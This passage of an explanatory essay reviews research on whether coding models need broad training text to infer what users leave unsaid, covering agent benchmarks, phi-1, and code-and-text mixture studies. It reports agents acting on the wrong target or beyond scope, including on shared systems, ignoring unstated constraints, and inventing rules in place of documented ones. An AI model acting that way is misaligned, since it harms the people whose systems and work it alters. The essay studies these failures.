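The eight models often failed to fix a problem after a complaint. They fixed 45% of the reported problems by the next submission and another 15% by the one after. They left the other 40% unfixed in both, although the same models met 84% of the requirements behind those problems when they had the full instruction.

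One reason is that a user reports a symptom, while the requirement is a general rule. In one task, the simulated user complains that a program doesn't release its network connection after it finishes reading a server's response. The rule is that the program must close the response exactly once, whether it finishes reading, hits an error or stops halfway. An agent can fix the case in the complaint, write a test for it, see the test pass and still break the rule.

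Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with partial instructions, by these eight models and four smaller ones, and assigned each a main cause. In 72, the agent had mishandled evidence about the requirements:

- In 25, it made up its own rule in place of one that the project documented.
- In 21, it ran a test that displayed the problem but never fixed it.
- In 11, it repaired the reported case and not the rule behind it.
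- In 10, it followed a mistaken belief of the user's that the records contradicted.
- In 5, it never ran the experiment that would have settled the question.

In 4 other attempts, a repair broke something that had worked. The remaining 24 attempts collapsed, for example by repeating the same action endlessly, and more than half of these came from the smaller models.

Research tasks were harder than programming tasks, even after accounting for their lower scores with the full instruction. A missing software requirement often produces an error when the agent runs the program, but a missing research requirement, such as a proper control group, causes no error, so the agent has to notice it in the records.

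TiGanEval can show only a limited amount about subject filtering because an agent can discover every requirement from the project. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether the agent looks for evidence and uses it. A model trained without text about shops could find the duplicate payments in the logs, but it might not identify them as a problem. The coffee-shop request comes with no logs, so the model has to get the missing requirements from its general knowledge or from the owner.

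Liu and colleagues studied how often real users leave things out, using 100 conversations between programmers and coding agents from SWE-chat, a public collection. In 56%, the first instruction did not cover everything that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later in those conversations, the agent could have inferred 52% before the user mentioned them. But by then the agent had often seen test results and error messages that did not exist at the start, so the 52% doesn't measure how many requirements it could have inferred from the first message and the original project alone.

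### What happens when different things are missing

Unlike TiGanEval, *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of leaving out different kinds of information. In 48 tasks, the researchers removed either the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits), or made them ambiguous. They ran five models in four agent programs and scored whether each agent finished the intended task and whether it respected all the constraints, counting an attempt as successful only if it did both.

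| What the agent was given | Finished | Respected constraints | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

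When constraints are missing, agents finish as often as they do with full information, so a benchmark that checked only for a finished task would miss the problem. But the 0% result isn't a fair measure of how well agents infer missing information. Huang and colleagues remove prohibitions from the request and still hold agents to them, though an agent may have had no way to guess some of them. They also never answer an agent's questions, so an agent that sensibly stops to ask what the goal is counts as not finishing.

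The comparison of models is more useful for choosing between a narrow model and a general one. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest success rates with full information, but came fourth and fifth out of five when information was ambiguous or missing. A developer who compared models only on precise problems could pick the wrong one for users who write vague requests.

An agent with access to live systems can do damage by guessing. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. They varied how clearly the request identified the action and its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or a shared one. Agents acted on the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the model and the agent program. The range was 56% to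 68% among runs in which they took action.

Vague targets reduced accuracy the most. When the request named the target exactly, 68% of the actions were correct and stayed within the proper scope. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", only 9% did. Yet the agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to other people's systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would not (65.5%). A broadly trained model has presumably read a lot about the harm careless deletions can do, but these mostly small, cheap models rarely applied that knowledge.

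Some missing information doesn't matter, because a model can easily fill it in. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies these cases by deleting information from tasks and running agents on each incomplete version several times. From 13 office tasks, Pu and colleagues made 233 incomplete versions. Agents always failed on 146 of these, sometimes succeeded on 54 and reliably filled the gap on 15. The other 18 had turned into different tasks that made sense as written. Pu and colleagues preferred to delete information that looked important and hard to guess, so these proportions don't describe ordinary requests. Researchers could use the same method to compare a narrow model with a general one. If the general model reliably filled a gap and the narrow one didn't, the subjects missing from the narrow model's training data would be a plausible reason.

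When a request lacks information that a model can't infer, the model should ask for it. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) focuses on this skill. It removes the goal or a technical detail from short programming problems, or replaces a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, solved 89% of the original problems and 9% of the altered ones. Much of this drop is due to the test's design, because reviewers kept an altered problem only if nobody could solve it without making assumptions.

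Li and colleagues learned more by scoring the questions that models asked. The questions from the coding tool Aider, running on GPT-5, covered 83% of the key points when it could reply only once, but only 38% over a scripted conversation. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical details in conversation. Noticing that information is missing and finding out what it is seem to be partly separate skills.

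### Reliability when the request stays the same

A model can also be brittle, meaning it handles a familiar form of a request but fails after a small change of wording, length or context. It may also succeed on one try and fail on the next with the same request. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a small DeepSeek model succeeded at least once in three tries in 40% of cases with ambiguous or missing information, but on all three tries in only 11%. Babe and colleagues found that even one student's reasonably clear description of how to capitalize every other letter of certain words led a model to write at least seven functions that behaved differently from one another. The description had worked when the student tried it, but partly by luck.

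### Broad training is not enough

The eight models in TiGanEval's main comparison are general models, and so are most of the others in these benchmarks. They do badly with partial instructions even when the missing requirements can be found, so broad training is not sufficient for inferring what users want. It could still be necessary, but testing that requires comparing these models with narrow ones, and none of the 2026 benchmarks does so.

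TiGanEval would also be too hard for many narrow models. Even with the full instruction, the four smaller models that Liu and colleagues tested met all the requirements in at most 16% of tasks, and two of them never did. A small coding model would probably also score near zero on both versions, so the difference between its scores would not show how well it understood the user's intent.

The students' problems are easier. Babe and colleagues used them to compare the pass@1 scores of StarCoderBase, a model trained mostly on code, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a general model from OpenAI.

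| Prompts | StarCoderBase | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' prompts (HumanEval) | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Students' first prompts that had worked with Codex | 65.3% | 44.8% |
| Students' first prompts that had failed with Codex | 7.8% | 10.9% |

StarCoderBase, the coding model, does worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo on the experts' harder problems but clearly better on the beginners' prompts that had worked before. This is some evidence against the idea that a model needs broad training to understand non-experts. However, those prompts had worked with Codex, which, like StarCoderBase, continues code from a description at the top. GPT-3.5-Turbo is a chat model, so the format may have lowered its score.

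The general model does three points better on the prompts that had failed, which probably left out more information. The hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but this one is small, and both models fail about nine times in ten. The models also differ in their post-training and perhaps in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the subjects in their training text.

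## What happens to a coding model trained on little besides code?

In June 2023, Microsoft researchers introduced phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained almost entirely on Python and explanations of Python. It is far behind current models, but *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports both its scores and its failures, including cases where a small change in wording made it write the wrong program.

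### How phi-1's developers chose its training text

Gunasekar and colleagues started with more than 35 billion tokens of text from two sources: Python files in The Stack, a public collection of source code, and StackOverflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Much of the code would not teach a beginner much. Many files made sense only alongside other files, and many just set constants or configured parts of a screen. The useful algorithms were often buried in long, poorly documented functions.

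To find the instructive parts, the researchers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples by their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the ratings from each file's embedding, a list of numbers that an existing code model uses to represent the text. They ran the classifier on the whole collection and kept about 6 billion tokens, a sixth of the total.

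Short functions that measure the distance between vectors scored well for educational value, while the setup code of a text-editor plugin, which mostly assigns starting values to variables, scored badly. Those scores make sense for a textbook, but a coffee-shop app consists largely of setup code, forms and buttons, so filtering for educational value may discard code that resembles what users ask for.

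This filter selected for quality among texts that were all about programming. The researchers had already narrowed the subject when they picked their two sources, so the filter's success is no evidence for or against removing off-topic text such as recipes.

Filtering the training text improved coding performance. A model with 350 million parameters trained on the unfiltered text solved 20 of the 164 HumanEval problems (12.19%) on its first attempt, and had stopped improving after about 200 billion tokens of training. A model of the same size trained on the filtered text solved 29 (17.68%) with less than half as much training.

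The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to write almost 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises, each pairing a description of a function with its code. Adding the textbooks raised the small model's score to 20.12%. The full-sized model reached 29% after pretraining on the filtered text and textbooks, and 50.6% after further training on the exercises. StarCoder, a coding model with 12 times as many parameters, scored 33.6%, or 40.8% with a specially written prompt.

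HumanEval problems also involve writing a function from a description, so the exercises could have helped mainly because they resembled the test. To check, Gunasekar and colleagues separated the test problems that closely matched an exercise from those that didn't, and retrained phi-1 without the matching exercises.

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1, retrained without close matches | StarCoder, special prompt |
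| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

The original phi-1's lead over StarCoder comes entirely from problems that resemble its exercises. It had not simply memorized the answers, because the retrained model did as well overall. A version retrained without 354,000 of the 879,500 exercises, including many only vaguely similar to the test, still scored 45.1%. Phi-1 seems to have become good at a familiar type of problem.

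### What made phi-1 fail

phi-1 could follow strange instructions if they were complete and clearly written. People who had not seen the exercises wrote 50 problems that were unlikely to appear in real software. One function, for example, had to sort two lists, join them, square every other entry, drop entries below a threshold and remove duplicates. GPT-4 graded the solutions and gave phi-1 52%, about the same as StarCoder's 51%.

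phi-1 did worse when prompts departed from the style of the exercises. Gunasekar and colleagues report that grammatical mistakes substantially reduced its performance, and that it ignored or misread parts of long prompts. In one example, they asked for a neural network with three layers and a method that applies each layer in turn and adds up the results. phi-1 wrote it correctly. When they extended the same prompt to four layers, phi-1 wrote a method that never used the individual layers.

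Adding `import torch` above the four-layer request tended to fix the problem. The line loads PyTorch, which the request already named, so it gave phi-1 no new information about what the user wanted. Even with that line, the printed answer includes a fifth layer and a mathematical operation that the prompt had not asked for.

Another prompt described a point that moves at random in one of three ways. In the third, "x stays unchanged" while y increases by 4, but phi-1 set x to 0. With the wording "x stays at x", it correctly left x unchanged. When the prompt listed the moves as pairs of numbers, phi-1 added extra ones, perhaps because it confused the list's numbering with the moves. It also had trouble with counting and layout. Asked for two text fields above three buttons, it created three text fields and put a button in the wrong place.

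These are reading failures, because the prompts stated every requirement that phi-1 missed. They matter for understanding what users want, since a busy café owner will probably make grammatical mistakes and won't write in the style of a Python exercise. But Gunasekar and colleagues didn't test whether phi-1 could infer an unstated requirement.

### Was the missing text to blame?

Gunasekar and colleagues found phi-1 less robust than ChatGPT and StarCoder when prompts were ambiguous, and suggest this "may be because we filter out certain types of data". They did not test this by putting the data back, and phi-1 had other disadvantages. It was small and was trained on only about 7 billion distinct tokens, in roughly eight passes. That is about five distinct tokens per parameter, and *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) finds that coding models need more data for their size than models of ordinary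 language do. Phi-1 also had trouble with long prompts, which Gunasekar and colleagues attribute to its mostly short training exercises.

StarCoder is also a coding model, so comparing it with phi-1 does little to show that a lack of off-topic text caused phi-1's weaknesses. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), StarCoder's corpus combined source code with programmers' own writing, such as bug reports, notes on changes and notebooks. If this writing made StarCoder more robust, messier writing about programming might have helped phi-1 without any off-topic text.

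Models trained on broad text can also struggle with long requests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex, a general GPT model further trained on Python. They built task descriptions from simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each added step cut the share of correct programs by a factor of two to three. At that rate, a model that got 40% right with two steps would get 13% to 20% right with three.

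A small model pretrained only on code can tolerate some mess in problem descriptions. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) altered the descriptions given to a version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, that had about 1 billion parameters. This version was trained on public code in many languages and then on contest problems, whose descriptions are typically four times as long as HumanEval's. The score is the share of problems solved when the model generates 1,024 programs and submits ten of them.

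| Change to the description | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13.5% |
| Seven words replaced by synonyms | 12.5% |
| 30 typing errors | 11.3% |
| Seven-place shuffling of words | 8.0% |
| Each word deleted with a probability of 40% | 6.7% |

AlphaCode's score fell only modestly with 30 typing errors in the problem description. The test was lenient, since a model with 1,024 tries can misread the problem in most of them and still succeed, whereas phi-1's users saw one answer. Even so, pretraining on code alone doesn't seem to leave a model unable to cope with changes in wording. phi-1's training on short, tidy exercises explains its brittleness more convincingly than its lack of knowledge about other subjects, though nobody has retrained it to test the two explanations separately.

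### Adding text to the mixture

A more direct way to study the effect of other subjects is to vary their share of the training data. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this while developing Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, comparing three mixtures of code, general text and mathematics on a model with 7 billion parameters (*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*).

| Test | Code only | 85% code, 10% text, 5% mathematics | 70% code, 20% text, 10% mathematics |
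| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common coding tests | 49.8 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 40.3 | 36.2 | 38.3 |
| MATH | 10.3 | 26.1 | 33.2 |
| GSM8K | 23.8 | 52.5 | 64.5 |
| MMLU | 42.8 | 56.8 | 62.9 |
| C-Eval | 35.9 | 57.1 | 64.0 |
| HellaSwag | 58.3 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| Printed average | 31.3 | 48.9 | 55.0 |

BigCodeBench tests whether a model can write programs that use many software libraries. MATH and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, and MMLU and C-Eval contain exam questions in English and Chinese. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sentence that plausibly comes next in a description of an everyday situation.

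Hui and colleagues chose the 70/20/10 mixture for the final models, writing that it "outperformed the others", including those with more code. It had the highest average score, but training only on code gave the best results on both coding measures. Compared with the model trained only on code, the model trained on the mixture scored 1.5 points lower on the common coding tests and 2 points lower on BigCodeBench, but 15 points higher on HellaSwag, 20 on MMLU and 41 on GSM8K.

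The table also contains two errors. The seven code-only scores average 37.3, not 31.3, though the other two averages are correct. The original table lists the middle mixture as 85/15/5, which adds up to 105, but the text gives it as 85:10:5. Neither error changes the ranking, since the 70/20/10 mixture still leads the code-only one by almost 18 points after the correction.

The model trained on the middle mixture, with 85% code, did worst on both coding tests. This is harder to explain, because it should have scored between the other two if other text simply took the place of useful code. Hui and colleagues suggest that text and mathematics help with code only once their share passes some threshold. Chance could also explain the result, because they report only one result for each mixture and don't say how much scores vary between training runs. If a modest change to the mixture can move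 the coding score by 5 or 6 points, the 1.5-point difference between the best two models is weak evidence that code alone is better.

The code-only model may also have been less narrow than it looks. Hui and colleagues say they built Qwen2.5-Coder by continuing to pretrain the general Qwen2.5 models. If the three test runs started from those models too, even the code-only one had already been trained on plenty of general text. The code category probably also included tutorials, blogs and documentation, which the developers had extracted from Common Crawl and counted separately from general text.

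None of these tests measures how well a model understands what users want. HellaSwag perhaps comes closest, because a model that can predict what people do next in a kitchen may have some idea of what happens behind a café counter. But choosing the most plausible of four sentences is much easier than noticing that an order form has no way to cancel an order. The result is only indirect evidence that a coding model needs other text to understand its users.

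In post-training, by contrast, Hui and colleagues removed most examples without code because they found that too many made the model worse at writing it. Such a filter could discard conversations in which an assistant only asks the user what they need. When Chen and colleagues collected practice problems for Codex, they discarded any that the model failed in all of 100 attempts, on the grounds that the problem was either too hard or too ambiguous. Both filters are sensible for raising scores on fully specified problems, but they leave a model with less practice at vague requests like the café owner's.

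### Starting from a general model

Many developers make a coding model by continuing to pretrain a general one. Several teams have compared such models with ones trained from scratch.

Meta made Code Llama by training its general Llama 2 models on another 500 billion tokens or more, of which 85% were code, 8% were text about code and 7% were general text. The version with 7 billion parameters then solved 33.5% of HumanEval problems, compared with 30.5% for a Llama 2 model ten times its size. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, also trained an identical 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same mixture. It finished training with a loss (average error in predicting the next token) that Code Llama had reached about halfway through, and the gap between the two models widened as training continued.

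But Llama 2 had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, so Code Llama had about five times as much training in total. Some of its advantage may come from the amount of training rather than its subjects. The from-scratch model's training mixture also included 15% text, so it wasn't purely a code model. A lower loss doesn't always mean better programs, either. In one AlphaCode run, the loss on new text started to rise after about 50,000 steps, while the share of contest problems solved kept rising.

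Stability AI found a similar advantage using coding tests instead of loss. In *Stable Code Technical Report*, Pinnaparaju, Adithyan and colleagues (2024) compared a 3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with one that started from the company's general model. They compared the two at equal numbers of code tokens, including the 100 billion from the general model's earlier training. The model that started from the general one stayed ahead throughout. Pinnaparaju and colleagues conclude that natural language helps with code, but the general model had also trained on 3.9 trillion tokens of other text, so the two models again differed greatly in total training.

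That difference hardly matters to a company choosing how to build a product, because somebody else has already paid for the general model, and starting from it seems to give better code for the same additional cost. It matters more for the hypothesis about intent, which is about models with equal training compute.

OpenAI got a different result with Codex. Chen and colleagues expected that starting from a model trained on general text would help, because users would describe programs in English. "Surprisingly", they write, it didn't improve the final model, though it did make training faster. They suggest that their code dataset may have been so large that the starting point stopped mattering. Code Llama's results don't fit that explanation well, since its dataset was larger and its advantage kept growing. Code Llama may have benefited more because Llama 2's general training was much longer,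 or the two teams may have measured different things. Chen and colleagues give no scores for the model trained from scratch.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has the most detailed comparison. Its original DeepSeek-Coder models trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, which *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) describes as 87% code and 13% natural language in English and Chinese. For version 1.5, the company took a general model and trained it on another 2 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder*, report these scores after post-training:

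| Test | From scratch, 6.7 billion parameters | From a general model, 6.9 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, several programming languages | 66.1% | 64.1% |
| MBPP, short Python problems | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| MATH, solved by writing programs | 28.6% | 34.1% |
| MMLU | 37.2% | 49.5% |
| HellaSwag | 55.0% | 72.2% |
| WinoGrande | 57.6% | 63.4% |

WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun-like gap in a sentence refers to, which often depends on common sense about people and objects. Much as in Alibaba's results, a model whose training included more general text gains a lot on tests of language and general knowledge and loses a point or two on tests of code. Two companies found this with different methods, so it is probably not due to chance.

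Guo and colleagues conclude that the best coding models are built on strong general ones. Their reason, which is close to the coffee-shop argument, is that "these models must also possess a deep understanding of human instructions". They call this evident, but their results don't demonstrate it. The coding tests come with precise instructions, and starting from a general model didn't raise the scores on them. The model that started this way was also trained on a different mixture of code and didn't practice filling gaps in the middle of a file, so the starting point wasn't the only change.

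Meta made an even narrower version of Code Llama by training it on 100 billion more tokens, 75% of them Python. This version scored 4 to 8 points higher on HumanEval. But in *Code Llama*, Rozière and colleagues report that it did slightly worse on the easier problems in APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems with longer and less direct descriptions. They say that understanding the prompt for these easier problems is often harder than writing the solution, which would suggest that the extra specialization had harmed the model's understanding.

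The reported figures support this only for the 34-billion-parameter model. With five attempts per problem, its success rate fell from 32.8% to 28.9% on introductory problems and from 8.8% to 7.8% on interview problems. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models improved on both. If narrower training generally damaged a model's ability to read prompts, the smaller models should probably have suffered too, since they have less room to keep what they learned before.

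### How much text developers use now

The share of code has varied a lot among coding models, but most developers have kept at least some text of other kinds.

| Model | General model as a start? | Code | Other training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SantaCoder (2023) | No | Nearly all | Comments and names inside the code |
| Code Llama (2023) | Yes | 85% | 8% about code, 7% general |
| DeepSeek-Coder (2024) | No | 87% | 13% natural language |
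| DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 (2024) | Yes | 70% | 17% about code, including Markdown and StackExchange; 7% about mathematics; 6% general |
| Stable Code (2024) | Yes | 80% | 20%, mostly technical and mathematical |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) | Yes | 70% | 20% general, 10% mathematics |
| Mify-Coder (2025) | Yes | 78% | 12% text, 10% mathematics |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | No | 34% | 56% web and general, 10% mathematics |

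For models built from a general-purpose model, the percentages cover only the added training. Code Llama's 7% of general text was in addition to all of Llama 2's training data, so code made up much less than 85% of the total text it was trained on.

The percentages also depend on what developers count as code. Stable Code's 80% includes Markdown files, which programmers use mainly for documentation in ordinary language. Markdown had a larger weight than Python. Kojic and colleagues include task descriptions, code reviews and educational explanations in the code share of JetBrains' Mellum 2. Even SantaCoder, which was trained only on source files, could learn some English from comments. A developer can therefore train a model on "only code" and still show it a fair amount of writing by and for programmers, but very little by people who don't program.

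Mify-Coder is a more recent small coding model from the Indian company Infosys. It has 2.5 billion parameters and was originally trained on business text. In *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model*, Infosys AI Research (2025) reports first training it on 50 billion tokens of code alone, then comparing mixtures with different shares of text and mathematics.

| Code / text / mathematics | 92.7 / 4.9 / 2.4 | 78 / 12 / 10 | 75.8 / 12.1 / 12.1 |
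| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 18.29% | 17.68% | 17.07% |
| HumanEval+ | 14.63% | 15.24% | 14.63% |
| CRUXEval-O | 12.38% | 17.50% | 14.88% |
| PandasEval | 36.63% | 37.62% | 36.63% |

On HumanEval, each mixture's score differs from the next by one problem out of 164. Scores on HumanEval+, which checks the same problems more strictly, also differ by one problem. Only CRUXEval-O shows a sizable change. In that benchmark, the model predicts the output of a short function, which tests how well it can trace a program, not how well it understands a person. The experiment suggests that a developer can replace some code with text and mathematics with almost no loss in coding scores, but it gives little reason to prefer 78% over 76%.

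Infosys included text because it considers this crucial for understanding instructions, but it used a classifier to select subjects close to the model's work and gave priority to science, engineering and technical documentation. It also included Wikipedia. Even so, the 12% of text probably contained few everyday complaints, such as a café owner's about a till. The company's mixture experiment varied the amount of mostly technical text, so we can't tell from it what text on more distant subjects would add.

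The finished Mify-Coder solved 91.21% of MBPP problems but only 53.66% of HumanEval problems. Qwen3-Coder, a larger coding model, scored 87.60% and 92.10%, respectively. Both tests ask for short Python functions, so Mify-Coder's gap of almost 38 points is surprising and could be a sign of brittleness. Its post-training examples included tasks modeled on evaluations, which might have suited one test better. For MBPP, Infosys reported the better score from two prompting methods. The company says it removed test problems from the training data.

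JetBrains gave its 2026 model, Mellum 2, more general text than code. That is far more general text than in these mixtures, but Mellum 2 had to learn language from scratch. Developers who add code to a general model may still do best with code as the largest part of the mixture. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) recommends keeping the source closest to the intended task dominant. It reports that a scheduler that automatically adjusted the mixture according to training loss cut that source to less than 5% within 5,000 steps, and the resulting model did worse than three trained on fixed mixtures. Letting loss alone set the proportions could therefore leave too little code, which is another reason to choose a mixture by testing the ability that users need.

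### Mostly ordinary text against only code

Li, Choi and colleagues, who developed AlphaCode, ran an experiment closer to the comparison needed to test the intent hypothesis. They pretrained models of about 1 billion parameters on different datasets, including MassiveText, which is mostly ordinary language with some code. They then trained the models on the same kind of contest problems. The table shows the share of new problems solved when a model could submit ten programs, chosen from 1,000 or 100,000 that it had generated.

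| Pretraining data | Ten chosen from 1,000 | Ten chosen from 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Python code only | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| MassiveText, mostly ordinary language | 9.7% | 21.2% |
| Code in all languages | 12.4% | 21.5% |

The model pretrained mostly on ordinary language beat the one pretrained only on Python by a wide margin. Part of the reason may be that the Python model was also trained on only Python solutions to contest problems and could submit only Python programs. Pretraining on code in all languages gave the best results, so the experiment doesn't show that off-topic text is better than more varied code.

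With more programs to choose from, however, the advantage of code over ordinary language almost disappeared. The final difference of 0.3 points is well within the margin of error (20.5% to 22.2%) that Li, Choi and colleagues give for the code model. The code model seems to write correct programs more often, but given enough tries, the other model solves about as many problems. The first column is more relevant to a person who asks for an app, because they usually want one good answer.

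Contest problems state exactly what the program must do, and on these the model with broader pretraining did no better than the model pretrained on varied code. This is compatible with the hypothesis, which predicts a benefit only for incomplete requests. Li, Choi and colleagues also tested the model pretrained on code on a selected set of problems after removing essential information from the descriptions. The share of correct programs fell from 17.1% with the original descriptions to 0.03%. But general knowledge could hardly have filled such large gaps, and they do not report the same test for their model of the same size pretrained on MassiveText.

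None of these teams varied the amount of off-topic text and then measured how well the models inferred what a user had left unsaid. AlphaCode's developers had two suitable models in 2022, but for this test they would have needed different problems that left out details a person who knew the setting could fill in.

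## Why might unrelated text help a model understand a request?

A coding model might need text about cafés or potatoes to understand its users. Such text could show the model what people usually want, teach simple skills that harder ones depend on, supply everyday facts, or accustom the model to the many ways people write. Only some of these explanations imply that a narrow model will do worse on vague requests in particular, while the others imply that it will be weaker in general.

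### Knowing what people usually want

Suppose the café owner asks for an app that will "show today's orders first". On reading A, the app sorts every order by date, with the newest at the top. On reading B, it puts today's orders in a queue with the oldest at the top, so that staff make drinks in the order customers asked for them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the probability of each reading:

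P(goal | request) ∝ P(request | goal) × P(goal)

The likelihood, P(request | goal), is the chance that someone with that goal would use those words. The prior, P(goal), is how probable the goal was before anyone read the request. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we divide the results for A and B by their sum to get probabilities.

In this invented example, someone who wants A would use these words with probability 0.6, and someone who wants B would use them with probability 0.4. One model was trained on a lot of text about cafés and gives B a prior of 0.8. The other was trained mainly on text about software, where lists often start with the newest item, and gives B a prior of 0.3.

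| | Model that knows cafés | Model that knows mainly software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior for B | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood × prior for A | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| Likelihood × prior for B | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| Probability of B after the request | 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.73 | 0.12 / 0.54 = 0.22 |

The two models interpret the words the same way but make different assumptions about cafés, so they write different programs. Each program can pass its own tests, because a test for A checks that the dates run from newest to oldest, while a test for B checks that the 8:05 order is above the 8:10 one.

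More detail can make up for a poor prior. Suppose the owner adds "so nobody waits too long", and someone who wants B is ten times as likely to add this as someone who wants A. The second model's probability for B then rises from 0.22 to 0.74, about the same as the first model's probability without the extra words. This fits the hypothesis that a general model's advantage is largest on short requests and shrinks as people give more detail. Even the first model would be wrong more than a quarter of the time if it acted on the short request, so it should probably ask a clarifying question.

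This account is a way of thinking about the problem, and its numbers don't come from measurements of any model. Training a model to predict tokens does not guarantee that it will combine priors and likelihoods correctly. A narrow model might also learn a good prior from the source code of existing till software, and a general model might learn a bad one from pages about online shops. The text that helps here is also somewhat related to the request, since pages about potatoes wouldn't help a model understand what the café owner wants.

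### Simple skills that harder skills need

Text about a different task could also help if a model has to learn easy skills before it can learn a hard one. Michaud and colleagues studied this with an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. A string of bits has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and parity 0 otherwise. Each input starts with control bits that determine which of the remaining "task bits" count toward the parity.

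A small version can be worked by hand. It has two control bits and four task bits, which here are 1 0 1 1.

| Control bits | Task bits to count | Number of ones | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 0 | First two: 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 | Last two: 1 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 1 | All four: 1 0 1 1 | 3 | 1 |

The last row is a composite task. A network that can already solve the first two rows only has to combine their answers, because an odd count plus an even count is odd. A network trained only on composite examples has to find all four relevant bits at once, because having three of them makes the answer no easier to predict than having none.

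The actual experiment had 64 task bits. Four simple tasks each used a different 4 of them, and the composite task used all 16. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of all five tasks, and 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples, even though all of the examples were of that task, compared with a fifth in the mixture.

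These networks had two hidden layers, so they could solve the simple tasks in one layer and combine the answers in the next. Networks with a single hidden layer learned more slowly from the mixture, but 19 of 40 still succeeded. Michaud and colleagues infer that broad training also helps in some way that doesn't depend on combining results across layers.

They caution that the task is "fairly contrived" and that it's unclear how strong such effects are in real tasks. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad corpus of text. The simple tasks in their experiment were parts of the hard one, so the result doesn't show that unrelated tasks help. The result would apply to the coffee-shop app only if working out what the owner wants depends on some simpler skill that programming text rarely exercises. Keeping track of what each person in a conversation knows might be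 such a skill, but programmers' forums seem to offer plenty of practice at that.

There is some evidence that training on text can help a model with unrelated tasks. In *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, Madasu and Srivastava (2022) pretrained small models on different kinds of text, including film and television reviews and 100,000 five-sentence children's stories. They then trained the models on tasks such as recognizing palindromes and finding the median of a list of numbers. The pretrained models did better than models of the same design without pretraining. In another comparison, models without pretraining never learned to recognize palindromes or anagrams, even from 10,000 examples.

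Most of the benefit remained when Madasu and Srivastava shuffled the words in each sentence of one collection. Average accuracy fell by about 2% for one type of model and rose by about 2% for another. A model can hardly learn what people want from shuffled sentences, so pretraining must have helped more generally. But pretraining on computer code helped too, so a coding model would presumably get this benefit without any stories or reviews.

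### Everyday knowledge and the pages that contain it

A model needs facts to form a good prior about cafés, and many of these facts probably come from pages that nobody would call high quality. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to sort 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats, to find out what models learn from different kinds of pages. Farming falls under the topic "Industrial", and recipes fall under the format "Tutorials".

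Wettig and colleagues then trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of these categories and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two tests. For MMLU, the exam questions, the predicted mixture contained much more science and technology than the web does, followed by history and health. It also contained more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, the test about everyday situations, the predicted mixture contained more pages about home, hobbies, fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials. A developer of a coding model would probably discard most of the hobby and fashion pages first.

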